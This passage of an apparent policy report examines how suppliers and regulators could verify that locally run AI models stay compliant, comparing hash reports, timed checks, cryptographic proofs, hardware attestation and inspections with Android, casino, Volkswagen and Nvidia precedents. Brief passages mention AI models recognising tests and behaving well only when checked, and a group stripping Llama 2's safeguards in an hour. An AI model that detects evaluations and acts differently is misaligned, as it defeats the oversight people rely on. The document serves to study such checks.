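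The enclosure has to be stronger for enforcement than for reporting. If the system only reports past use, tampering just has to leave visible traces that an inspector can find later. If the system is meant to ensure that the chip will follow a rule in future, the enclosure must permanently disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the guarantee processor. In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the chip's data path, so it can control what enters and leaves without relying on the rest of the chip.

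Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the parts to all leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Fitting the parts to existing chips would be faster but might make them easier to remove. The change would take longer for local models, because an old graphics card can still run a 4-gigabyte model long after it has become useless for training frontier models.

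O'Gara and colleagues don't intend these mechanisms for users like the clinic. They think overseeing a few large developers is more feasible and more desirable than overseeing many small users. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 were high-end AI chips for data centres, so rules for those chips would affect few other people. They also warn that governments could use the mechanisms for surveillance, a risk that would extend to many more people if consumer graphics cards contained the mechanisms.

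### Verification without trusted chips

Rival governments may not trust any chip manufacturer. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, sets out a design for that situation. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. The design, still a working draft, would let one country check another's AI data centres without either trusting the other's electronics:

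1. Devices called network taps copy all the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers. They hash it and send the verifier only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the original data and a list of what it contains.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random, and the operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
4. Each side has its own computer there, which reconstructs the requests, reruns the model and checks the results against the agreed rules.
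5. If the two computers agree, a brief verdict leaves the building.

Both sides need to trust only simple parts without programmable logic, such as a splitter that copies a light signal by joining glass fibres. An inspector can examine the splitter under a microscope. Cankaya recommends this approach partly because researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

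The taps are useful only if no traffic can bypass them, so the design depends on physical security. The verifier monitors who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the wiring of the taps, the outer perimeter, and any radio or sound signals that might carry hidden messages. Under these conditions, the taps record every request that crosses the network, including those the operator would rather not submit, which neither attestation nor cryptographic proofs can do.

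These conditions don't exist at a clinic. A data centre's users are elsewhere, so their prompts and the model's answers have to cross the network. A doctor types at the workstation running the model and reads the answer on its screen, so a network tap would capture neither the prompt nor the answer. Guarding the building wouldn't help much, because a 4-gigabyte model fits on a phone, and guards would have to search staff when they arrive and follow them home. Similar monitoring of someone running a model at home would mean recording every visitor and device in the house.

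Taps, sensors and guards would also cost too much for a workstation. Cankaya expects operators and governments to accept verification only if it costs less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a $4,000 workstation, the 10 percent limit is $400.

One part of the design does suit the clinic. Only hashes leave the building, and any examination of the underlying data happens on site, as it would with a visiting auditor.

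### The five constraints compared

The table compares what each method can show the clinic's supplier if the owner controls all the ordinary software on the workstation but does not tamper with protected chips.

| | Signed hash report | Timed check | Check of answers | Cryptographic proof | Hardware anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the weights | An approved copy exists somewhere | What is in the checked memory at that moment, if the supplier's clock is next to the machine | Which model processed the submitted answers | Which model produced each submitted run | Which file the measured program loaded |
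| Configuration | Approved files exist somewhere | As above | Many changes of settings, in the submitted answers | That the filter and instructions applied to each submitted run, if the proof includes them | That the filter handled each signed answer, if it is part of the measured program |
| Measured behaviour | Which file an earlier score belongs to | Nothing | An estimate, if the machine cannot recognise the test | A score on a fixed set of questions | A score on a fixed set of questions |
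| Permitted use | Nothing | Nothing | Some evidence, if a person reads the prompts and answers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Exclusivity | Nothing | A limit on the spare memory of one card | Nothing | Nothing | Only approved software on one locked-down machine, but nothing about other machines |
| What the supplier must trust | The clinic's reporting program | The clinic's description of its hardware | The clinic's choice of answers | The proof system and the program that checks the proof | The chip's manufacturer and the measured code |
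| Extra computing | Seconds per report | Half a second to several minutes per check | One pass through a trusted copy per answer | About 50 to 95 times the original run | Under 11% in Chantasantitam and colleagues' tests on server hardware |

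## What have similar checks on other people's machines shown?

Companies and regulators were checking software on phones, slot machines and cars that other people controlled long before anyone proposed compliance proofs for local AI models. The people being checked often had good reason to cheat, so these schemes are some guide to what works in practice.

### Android phones: from software signals to hardware

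A bank with an Android app has to decide which phones to trust, and Google has offered app developers a check for this purpose since the mid-2010s. The phone and its owner are the prover, Google is the verifier, and the bank is the relying party. Google's developer documentation for the current version, the Play Integrity API, describes an exchange that goes roughly like this:

1. When a customer starts a sensitive action, such as a payment, the bank's app asks Google's software on the phone for a verdict and passes along a hash of the action.
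2. Google's software gathers evidence about the phone and sends it to Google's servers.
3. The servers return an encrypted verdict tied to that hash.
4. The app forwards the verdict to the bank's server, which allows or refuses the payment.

The bank checks the phone whenever the customer requests a payment, rather than at a fixed interval. If the phone fails the check or doesn't respond, the payment doesn't go through, and nobody has to investigate.

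The older version, SafetyNet Attestation, relied mostly on a Google program that inspected the phone's software and reported what it found. But an owner who has replaced the operating system controls what any program on the phone can see. The clinic's reporting program has the same weakness. In 2020 Google began telling developers whether a SafetyNet result was based on ordinary measurements or on a key held in the phone's hardware. It announced the move to Play Integrity in 2022 and shut SafetyNet Attestation down in 2025.

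In December 2024 Google announced on its Android developers' blog that verdicts on phones with Android 13 or later would depend on hardware-backed signals, mainly because these would be harder and more expensive for attackers to defeat. Google also expected to collect about 90 percent fewer signals from each phone and to answer up to 80 percent faster. The change improved privacy as well as security, because a signed statement from the chip replaced much of the data collected from the phone.

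If every phone's hardware signed with a different permanent key, apps could use the key to track the phone's owner. Android's compatibility rules therefore suggest that manufacturers share one attestation key among at least 100,000 phones, but if that key leaks, attestations from all of those phones become suspect. Google publishes a list of revoked keys. It also designed a replacement for shared keys, mandatory for new phones from Android 13, in which its servers issue short-lived certificates to each phone.

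In a January 2025 review of its security work, Google reported that apps using Play Integrity features saw, on average, 80 percent less use from unverified and untrusted sources. This drop shows that the check turns people away, but not how many of them meant harm. Owners who unlock their phones to install another operating system generally fail the middle of Play Integrity's three levels, "device integrity", and may lose access to contactless payments, banking apps and some games.

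The developers of GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android, object that their fully updated system fails this level while an outdated phone running its original software can pass. Google has partly addressed this by requiring a security update within the past year for the top level, "strong integrity". But the requirement applies only to Android 13 and later, so a phone stuck on Android 12 can still reach that level with older patches. GrapheneOS's developers ask app companies to use Android's hardware attestation directly and add the GrapheneOS signing keys to their lists of accepted systems. The hardware can identify either system, and each bank chooses whether to accept it.

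The clinic's supplier would face the same choice, because accepting only a few operating systems and drivers would exclude some clinics that had done nothing wrong. It would also have less leverage than the bank, which can withhold the payment itself.

### Casino machines: hashes, seals and licences

A slot machine's program sets the odds. A casino that secretly replaced the program could take more from players than the law allows, and a dishonest employee could replace it to pay an accomplice. Regulators therefore check the software on machines that casinos own.

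A laboratory first tests a gambling machine's program, and the regulator then approves a specific version with a known hash. Many regulators adopt GLI-11, a technical standard from the private laboratory Gaming Laboratories International. It requires the machine to check its own software for unauthorised changes and block anything that fails. The machine must also let an inspector check the software externally, either by plugging a separate device into a port or by removing the storage medium and reading it elsewhere.

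Some regulators also check machines over a network. Queensland, Australia, publishes a protocol called QCOM for connecting machines to a central monitoring system. The system sends a machine a seed, and the machine returns a hash of its program computed with that seed. This works almost the same way as the clinic's daily report, with the seed as the nonce, and has the same honest-copy problem. Inspectors can avoid that problem by reading the storage medium on their own equipment, provided the machine contains no other storage.

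Casino regulators also use physical controls. The National Indian Gaming Commission, the US federal agency for tribal casinos, wrote internal control standards that called for staff independent of the slot department to verify a sample of game programs at least once a year. Machines with possible jackpots above $100,000 needed locked or sealed circuit boards, so that nobody from the slot department could reach the program alone. Pennsylvania requires casinos to log everyone who opens a machine. Manufacturers, operators and senior employees also need licences, which they can lose.

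These controls have failed at times. In 1989 Nevada regulators accused American Coin, a Las Vegas company, of rigging hundreds of its video poker and keno machines to avoid paying top jackpots. The company lost its licence. This is the closest casino parallel to a dishonest clinic, because American Coin both owned the machines and programmed them.

Payment records can expose this kind of fraud without any hash. An honest video poker machine deals a royal flush about once in 40,000 hands, so it should deal about ten in 400,000. The chance that it deals none is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. A rigged program can't evade this test by behaving honestly only while being tested, because every hand played for money counts. Casinos can also compare the machine's counters with the cash in its box.

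Regulators' own staff can also subvert checks. In the 1990s, Ronald Harris, a programmer at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, tampered with the equipment that inspectors used to check machines. Some machines came out of inspection with hidden code that paid out to a player who knew a trick. He was caught only after an accomplice won a suspicious keno jackpot in Atlantic City, and he was sentenced to seven years in prison. The inspectors' equipment was the root of trust, and nobody was checking it. A supplier that installs reporting software on thousands of workstations gives its own employees a similar opportunity to tamper.

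The clinic could use seals, an entry log and a yearly visit, as casinos do. But casinos have another protection that the clinic would lack. Gamblers come to a licensed floor full of cameras, where machines count every bet, so an unapproved machine in a back room earns nothing from them, whereas a doctor could still use an unapproved model on a laptop.

### Volkswagen: approved software that recognised the test

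US regulators approved diesel cars after measuring their exhaust in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's engine software detected this test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure, according to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued on 18 September 2015. The software let the emission controls work fully during a test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that irritate the lungs and contribute to smog.

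Thompson, Carder and colleagues at West Virginia University found the excess emissions by testing cars outside the laboratory. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), they put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle.

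| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit |
|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times |
| Volkswagen Passat | 5 to 20 times |
| BMW X5 | Generally at or below the limit, except on long climbs |

Both Volkswagens had met the limit on the rollers. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a recall that was supposed to fix the problem. The California Air Resources Board then tested repaired cars. One method was to repeat part of the official laboratory cycle, and emissions rose as the run went on. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

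The EPA's first notice covered about 482,000 cars with 2-litre engines, and the later addition of cars with larger engines brought the US total to about 590,000. Volkswagen put the worldwide number at about 11 million. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties, or about $7,300 for each US car. Buying cars back and compensating owners cost much more. According to the statement of facts in the plea agreement, employees later improved the test detection by having the software read the steering angle, and installed the new version in cars already on the road.

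A signed hash report would not have caught any of this, because the software was already deceptive when regulators approved it. The hashes would have matched those of the approved software, whose test result was misleading.

The road test worked because the software could not easily tell the researchers' driving from a customer's. The European Union added road tests to car approval in 2017. AI models can also sometimes recognise a test, but checking their everyday answers is harder than measuring a car's exhaust on the road because the answers can be confidential.

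Volkswagen's fraud was also unusually easy to generalise from, because one company had written the software for millions of cars. Testing a few rented or borrowed cars was enough to expose them all. An outsider who suspected the clinic's supplier of shipping a model that behaved well only in tests could likewise test a few copies. The supplier could not check its customers this way, because each of 10,000 clinics can alter its workstations differently, so a finding about one clinic is weak evidence about the others.

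### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence and the Chip Security Act

US export rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, which gives smugglers an incentive to buy them through other countries. In response, NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025. The software lets owners of data-centre graphics cards show auditors from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency, which cards they have and where those cards are. NVIDIA says it now covers more than 100,000 cards.

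*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes a free service, also available as open source, that maps a customer's cards around the world, monitors their health and checks their integrity cryptographically. The service estimates location from server data and message delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Its signed reports require chip support that only the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations have, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). For older cards, a verifier presumably has to rely more on ordinary software running on the owner's servers.

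Message timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that Voltgrid News cites. That is precise enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not to distinguish between data centres in the same city. It also does not show who is using the chip. A customer in China could rent a card in Malaysia over the internet, and the card would still report its true location.

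On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require Fleet Intelligence for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. An earlier report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described a narrower rule under which cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to join a monitoring programme to become official partners. In the November announcement, NVIDIA also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery. The announcement didn't give a start date for the requirement, list the chips covered or state what would happen to a provider that refused.

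NVIDIA can withhold the next shipment. A sales executive at one of its partners, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would gladly adopt the tool if it helped customers get approved for chips, but he worried about the extra delay for honest buyers. The obvious weakness of relying on NVIDIA is that it profits from the sales it would have to stop.

Congress may take part of that decision away from the company. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that reliably shows whether anyone has diverted them. The mechanism need not be in the chip. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations (signed statements by a company) and location trackers as possibilities. An earlier draft on file with the House Rules Committee likewise accepted periodic certifications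 by a US-headquartered company. The law could therefore end up relying on paperwork, depending on what the Commerce Department chooses.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says NVIDIA's technical staff privately told him the opposite, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). There is no written record of this, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm it. But the company's decision to require its own location tool makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain, at least for rough location on recent chips. The decision doesn't show whether the tool would withstand a smuggler with money and engineers, and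 the association has a stronger case in calling it untested.

Other critics think the bill is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits without requiring surprise ones. Rehman also points out that the basic mechanisms would be due a year after enactment, up from 180 days in the original bill, and that stronger ones might take about four years. The committee's version would require reports to the government when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status or shows signs of tampering, so a missing confirmation would count as a warning.

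The Act was not law as of 9 December 2026. The committee had approved it 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*), and its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The text of that bill, released on 8 December, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) names the Chip Security Act as one of three export laws in the package and notes that both chambers had yet to hold final votes. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require an advanced chip to have a valid licence before it could connect.

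Very little of this applies to local models, because Fleet Intelligence covers data-centre cards, and a report of location and integrity does not show which model is running. The scheme is useful mainly as a test of whether a seller can make regular reports a condition of supply, which is easier when customers must keep buying the hardware.

### Where the reliability came from

No one has measured how much each part contributed, so these are rough judgements:

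| | Software | Hardware | Inspection | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android phones | Most of it under SafetyNet, much less now | Most of it on recent phones | None | Immediate but mild: the app refuses to work |
| Casino machines | Useful for finding a wrong version quickly | Locks and seals more than chips | Most of it | Strong: lost licences and prison |
| Volkswagen diesels | Negative, because the software produced the false result | None | All of it, once the measuring moved to the road | Very large, but too late to prevent the fraud |
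| Fleet Intelligence | Inventory and rough location | Signed reports on the newest chips | Site visits, of unknown frequency | Possible loss of supply, though NVIDIA has stated no penalty |

Software checks worked best when the people running them didn't want to defeat them. A hash check in a casino finds machines that a technician forgot to update, and Fleet Intelligence will help an honest cloud company keep track of its GPUs. When owners had a motive to cheat, Google moved to hardware-based checks, and casino regulators relied on people who could open the machines' cabinets.

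Google doesn't need inspectors because it only has to check the phone making the request. Customers can own any number of modified phones, as long as they don't use them for banking. The casino regulator and the chip exporter both send people to inspect machines, because they have the harder job of finding out what happens on machines that don't contact them. The supplier has the same problem if it wants exclusivity.

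Volkswagen is the best evidence against relying on penalties alone. The possible fines were public and very large, yet the company cheated for years, presumably because it thought it was unlikely to be caught. Casino penalties involve less money but follow from constant checks. Fleet Intelligence has no such record yet. The most informative result would be a site visit that found cards missing while the software still reported them in place.

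## When should a regulator or licensor accept software-only proofs?

The EU's AI Act does not require people who run local models to send periodic machine attestations, and neither do the reported terms of the White House's testing framework or of the AI bill that US senators are drafting. A supplier can still ask for these reports in a contract, and a regulator can accept them as evidence that someone has met other legal duties. Whether software-only reports are good enough depends mostly on who runs the model and what they would lose by sending a false report.

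### Duties under the EU AI Act

Under the Act, the company that puts an AI system on the market is its provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Someone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer, so most of the Act does not apply to a hobbyist at home.

Most of the deployer's duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery. Drafting visit notes is not among these examples, so an EU clinic whose doctors used the model only for paperwork would probably have none of these duties.

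The deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor its operation, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces that part of the Act. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay. These duties all fall on people and organisations, and the deployer can keep a local model's logs on its own machine without sending a hash to any outside party.

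A deployer may still have to show that it complied with the Act. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that most mid-sized companies have a policy for keeping logs, but often can't prove that the policy covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A dated, signed log like the one the clinic already produces would help.

These duties do not apply yet. Late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected, according to an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). By October 2026, the standards bodies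 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A later standard could conceivably name attestation as a way to meet the monitoring duty.

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, or repurposes an ordinary one in a way that makes it high-risk, takes on the provider's duties. Diagnostic software usually counts as a medical device in EU law, so a clinic whose doctors began diagnosing with their note-drafting model might become the provider of a high-risk system. The supplier would then normally owe the clinic documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The clause against diagnosis in the clinic's contract is therefore worth having, even though no attestation can show that the doctors obey it.

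It is less clear how much retraining counts as a substantial modification. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a separate test for general-purpose models, under which a modifier can become the provider of a new model by using a third of the computing power that went into the original. Meta reported about 184,000 hours of graphics card time for the smallest Llama 2 model, so a third would be about 61,000 hours. One group removed Llama 2's safeguards in an hour on a consumer card. The threshold identifies companies that build substantially new models but misses the modifications that matter most for safety.

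One prohibition already applies to local models. Since 2 December 2026, deployers have been prohibited from using AI to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The amending law covers a deployer who gets around a model's safeguards to do this. A daily hash of the approved files would not reveal a violation, because the deployer could use another model.

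### Federal policy in the United States

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary cybersecurity tests of powerful models before their release. On 4 August the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reported that the finished framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities and exempted US companies that publish their weights. Nine days later PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026), relying on a WIRED report, described plans to include open models once they reached the frontier. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check the wording.

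Both versions concern what a developer does before release, as does the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar are negotiating. That bill would require developers to design against catastrophic risks and would let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would cover only the most advanced models, and the senators had published no text by mid-September. If the final bill covers open-weight models, the government could stop a developer from publishing one, but the reported terms would place no duty on a clinic that had already downloaded one.

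A government has more options when the developer hosts the model, because the developer can switch off a hosted model but not one that people have downloaded. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide.

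### Which provers a software-only proof suits

A software-only proof suits an identifiable organisation that wants to comply and could lose its licence for violations. Most of its lapses will be accidental, and a daily hash detects those well. If someone falsifies the reports, the supplier knows which organisation to sue.

An anonymous user can choose not to enrol. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that free programs run compressed versions on consumer hardware without any cloud company seeing them. If a law required every local user to report, most of the reports would come from people who already meant to comply, since someone who had stripped a model's safeguards to commit a crime would be unlikely to register it.

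Even if an organisation's leaders act in good faith, its staff may not follow the rules. Gomes cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. A clinic's manager could sincerely but wrongly believe that the staff use only the approved model, so even a willing clinic's reports are poor evidence that no other model is in use.

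| Who runs the model | What a verifier could reasonably accept | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A clinic drafting paperwork | Software-only reports and occasional inspections | Most lapses are accidental, and the clinic is answerable |
| A hospital using the model for diagnosis | Hardware-backed evidence for each answer, and inspections | An error can injure a patient before the next report |
| A firm that would save a lot by switching models | Surprise inspections, with hardware-backed reports if possible | It has a reason to fake a software-only report, and the means |
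| An anonymous individual | No report | The people of most concern would not enrol |

### Giving a weak signal legal weight

A contract can cover what the hash leaves out. Every three months, the clinic's manager could sign a statement that nobody has altered the reporting program and that staff use no other model to draft notes. If the statement is false, the supplier can claim for breach of contract without having to show how anyone fooled the software. An honest manager would also have a reason to ask the technician and the doctors before signing.

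Lying to a government carries heavier penalties. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is a crime with a maximum sentence of five years. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly uses a false record to get paid by the government owes three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim, and a whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. Suppose a public insurer paid for notes only if an approved model had drafted them. A receptionist who knew about a second model would have a financial reason to report it. This helps with the honest-copy problem because the staff, unlike the supplier, can see which program the doctors open.

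Inspections can detect a second model when the software can't. If the clinic stands to lose a $20,000 contract, deterring it takes a detection risk above 2.5 percent a month. If an unannounced visit has an even chance of finding the second model, an average of one visit a year creates a risk of about 4 percent a month, which is enough. If the supplier visits only one clinic in five each year, the risk falls to 0.8 percent a month, and the penalty has to exceed $60,000 to deter the same clinic. The supplier can't raise the penalty indefinitely, because American courts often refuse to enforce a contractual sum far above the likely loss.

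Product liability gives suppliers their own reason to want reports. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. As Gomes explains, the directive treats commercially supplied software as a product, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was negligent. A company that substantially modifies the product can become liable as its manufacturer. Free open-source software developed outside commercial activity is exempt. If a bad letter harms a patient and that day's hash shows that the file was altered, the supplier has evidence that someone at the clinic changed the model. A matching hash is weaker evidence for the clinic because of the honest-copy problem.

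A safe harbour promises lighter treatment to those who follow stated practices, and Sokhansanj proposes safe harbours tailored to local AI. In a close precedent from health regulation, a 2021 US law requires the Department of Health and Human Services, when it sets fines under health-privacy rules, to consider whether an organisation had recognised security practices in place for the previous 12 months. A similar rule could reduce penalties for a clinic that sent its reports and disclosed its own lapses promptly.

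A cheater can earn the same protection as an honest operator with a folder of approved files and a script. A regulator should therefore offer reduced fines instead of immunity, and withdraw the reduction if it finds that a report was knowingly false. These terms would give a cheater more to lose by enrolling than by staying out.

### The dispute over trusted computing

A regulator that finds these arrangements too weak could insist on hardware anchoring. As the comparison of mechanisms showed, this gives stronger evidence when the owner controls the software. It can also require less disclosure, since the supplier need not read the notes. Gomes adds that chips could combine their measurements to support a general conclusion, such as that a training run stayed below an agreed size, without revealing how the model was trained.

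The main objection predates the AI debate. In 2002 Richard Stallman, founder of the free software movement, argued that the industry's "trusted computing" plans should be called "treacherous computing" because they would make a computer obey outside companies over its owner. He warned of documents that only one company's program could open and files that authorities could remotely make unreadable. In 2015 he concluded that the security chips in PCs had failed as a tool for such control and were not dangerous. He later reversed that view, citing newer chips and Google's checks on Android phones.

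In 2003, Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called "owner override". It would let a person physically at the computer make its chip attest to software other than what was running. The chip would still warn owners about malware installed remotely, but companies could not use its reports to control owners.

The clinic's supplier could not accept an owner override, because it wants hardware anchoring to keep the clinic from making the chip report falsely. No design can give the owner final control over what the machine reports and also give an outsider evidence the owner cannot falsify. Disagreements about trusted computing are mostly about which of these matters more. A hospital group with its own IT department might gladly accept a locked machine for one task, but the same lock on every personal computer would be a much larger loss.

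Hardware anchoring also shifts power to the companies that make chips and keep the lists of approved software. As a mild example, GrapheneOS complains that Google's check fails its fully patched phones. Gomes acknowledges a worse possibility, that governments could use the controls to watch or shut down computing they find inconvenient. A rule that required attestation from the graphics card would also exclude most clinics' current machines because they are too old, even if their owners are honest.

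*The Open-Weight Paradox* nevertheless comes down in favour of hardware. Gomes argues that restricting access to weights pushes people toward unmonitored copies and foreign providers, and harms countries that cannot train their own models. Only 30 countries host public cloud centres with graphics cards, according to research that Gomes cites. The paper would leave the weights open and govern the chips that run them, beginning with three rules:

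1. Chips keep a signed record of training runs above a set size.
2. The most capable models run only on particular attested machines.
3. Machines under the scheme prove their compliance at regular intervals.

The third rule resembles a periodic compliance proof backed by hardware. A machine that misses its check-in would lose some capabilities but would not shut down at once. Offline machines could check a licence locally and renew it when a connection or a physical delivery became available. Repeated violations would lead to closer monitoring, then to loss of certification, and finally to an international body modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency. To limit abuse, Gomes wants any restriction to require approval from several parties, every decision to be recorded in tamper-evident logs, rules to expire unless renewed, and civil society groups to have seats.

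Gomes admits that existing chips would stay outside the scheme for years, and compares this to the phase-out of leaded petrol, when governments set rules for new production and allowed a transition period. The comparison suits data centres, which replace their chips to stay competitive, but it fits local models poorly. Gomes values open weights partly because people without special equipment can run small versions on conventional servers. Most of those servers lack the hardware the scheme needs, so it would either leave these users ungoverned or shut them out.

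Sokhansanj begins with the interests of owners, such as doctors, lawyers and political activists, who often choose local models for privacy. The paper proposes voluntary safeguards and oversight shared among several overlapping bodies. There is little evidence so far to support compulsory measures, because, as Sokhansanj notes, research on misuse has mostly studied large closed models. This lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, since misuse on private machines is hard to trace.

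Voluntary measures seem better for small users. They cost little and catch accidents, whereas a hardware mandate would greatly reduce users' control and miss most of the machines already in use. Voluntary measures do nothing about an owner who intends harm. For such people, a government would do better to rely on ordinary criminal investigation and on testing dangerous models before anyone publishes the weights. Gomes's proposal is more convincing for large data centres, which have fewer owners and newer hardware.

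### A reporting policy for the clinic

The policy below assumes that the clinic uses its model only to draft notes and letters. No prompt, answer or patient's name goes to the supplier.

| What the clinic provides | How often | Type of evidence | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of every file on the manifest, computed with a fresh nonce, and the settings now in use | Daily, at a random time | Software | To catch accidental changes |
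| Answers to 200 new dose questions about invented patients, asked through the doctors' program | Weekly | Software | To notice changes in behaviour |
| A hash of each prompt and draft | As the model finishes each draft | Software | To fix the record before an inspection |
| A quote from the workstation's TPM covering the start-up programs | With each daily report | Hardware the workstation probably already has | To tie the reports to one machine |
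| The manager's signed statement on permitted use and other models | Every three months | A person's word | To make someone answerable |
| Access for an inspector | Unannounced, once a year on average | Inspection | To check what the machine can't show |

Each draft's hash should include a random number that stays at the clinic. Otherwise the supplier could guess the contents of a short note, hash the guess and see whether it matched. Eighty hashes a day come to less than 3 kilobytes.

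A model with a true refusal rate of 97.5 percent would often miss the weekly pass mark of 195 out of 200 by chance. The supplier should instead combine four weeks of results and investigate if the model sets a dose in more than 30 of the 800 answers. That rule would raise a false alarm for the same model only about 1 percent of the time, and would catch a model that refuses 95 percent of the time in about 94 percent of cases. All four weeks must test the same configuration, which the daily hashes and settings help to confirm if the clinic is honest.

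Hardware protection is necessary when a claim has to hold even if the clinic's own administrator tries to falsify it. Keeping the signing key in the TPM is a cheap first step that prevents anyone from copying the key to another machine, but the administrator could still give the chip a false report to sign. To show that the approved filter had handled every note, the clinic would need a locked-down workstation that measured the model and filter, or a server with a protected graphics card. The supplier should not insist on either for drafting letters.

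The inspector checks permitted use and exclusivity. During a visit, the inspector picks ten of the recorded drafts at random, reruns their prompts on a trusted copy of the model inside the building, and compares the drafts with the patients' files to see whether doctors used them. The inspector also compares totals. If the clinic filed 100 notes on a day when the workstation recorded 80 drafts, someone should be able to explain who or what wrote the other 20. Some doctors will have typed their own notes, so the inspector needs to talk to them and look at the other computers they use. Anyone who sees these records must be legally bound to keep them confidential, and the inspector should take away conclusions but no copies.

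The clinic should keep its full logs on the premises for at least six months. This is the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems, though the Act probably would not apply that minimum to the clinic. Health-record rules may require a longer period.

If a hash is wrong, the supplier telephones the clinic the same day, and the clinic stops drafting with the model until it has restored the approved files. The clinic then has two working days to explain the change. If a technician's entry or an automatic update explains it, the supplier records the lapse and charges nothing. An unexplained change leads to an unannounced visit. A clinic that reports its own mistake before the next check should never be worse off than one that waits for the supplier to find it.

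Missing reports need a milder response, since the most likely cause is a broken router. The clinic may keep using the model to draft notes for three days. After that, staff write notes by hand until the workstation answers a fresh nonce. More than five missed reports in a month lead to a visit, unless the clinic announced a closure in advance. The supplier should not build in an automatic shutdown, because the administrator could remove it and a fault in the supplier's server might leave an honest clinic without its model during the working day.

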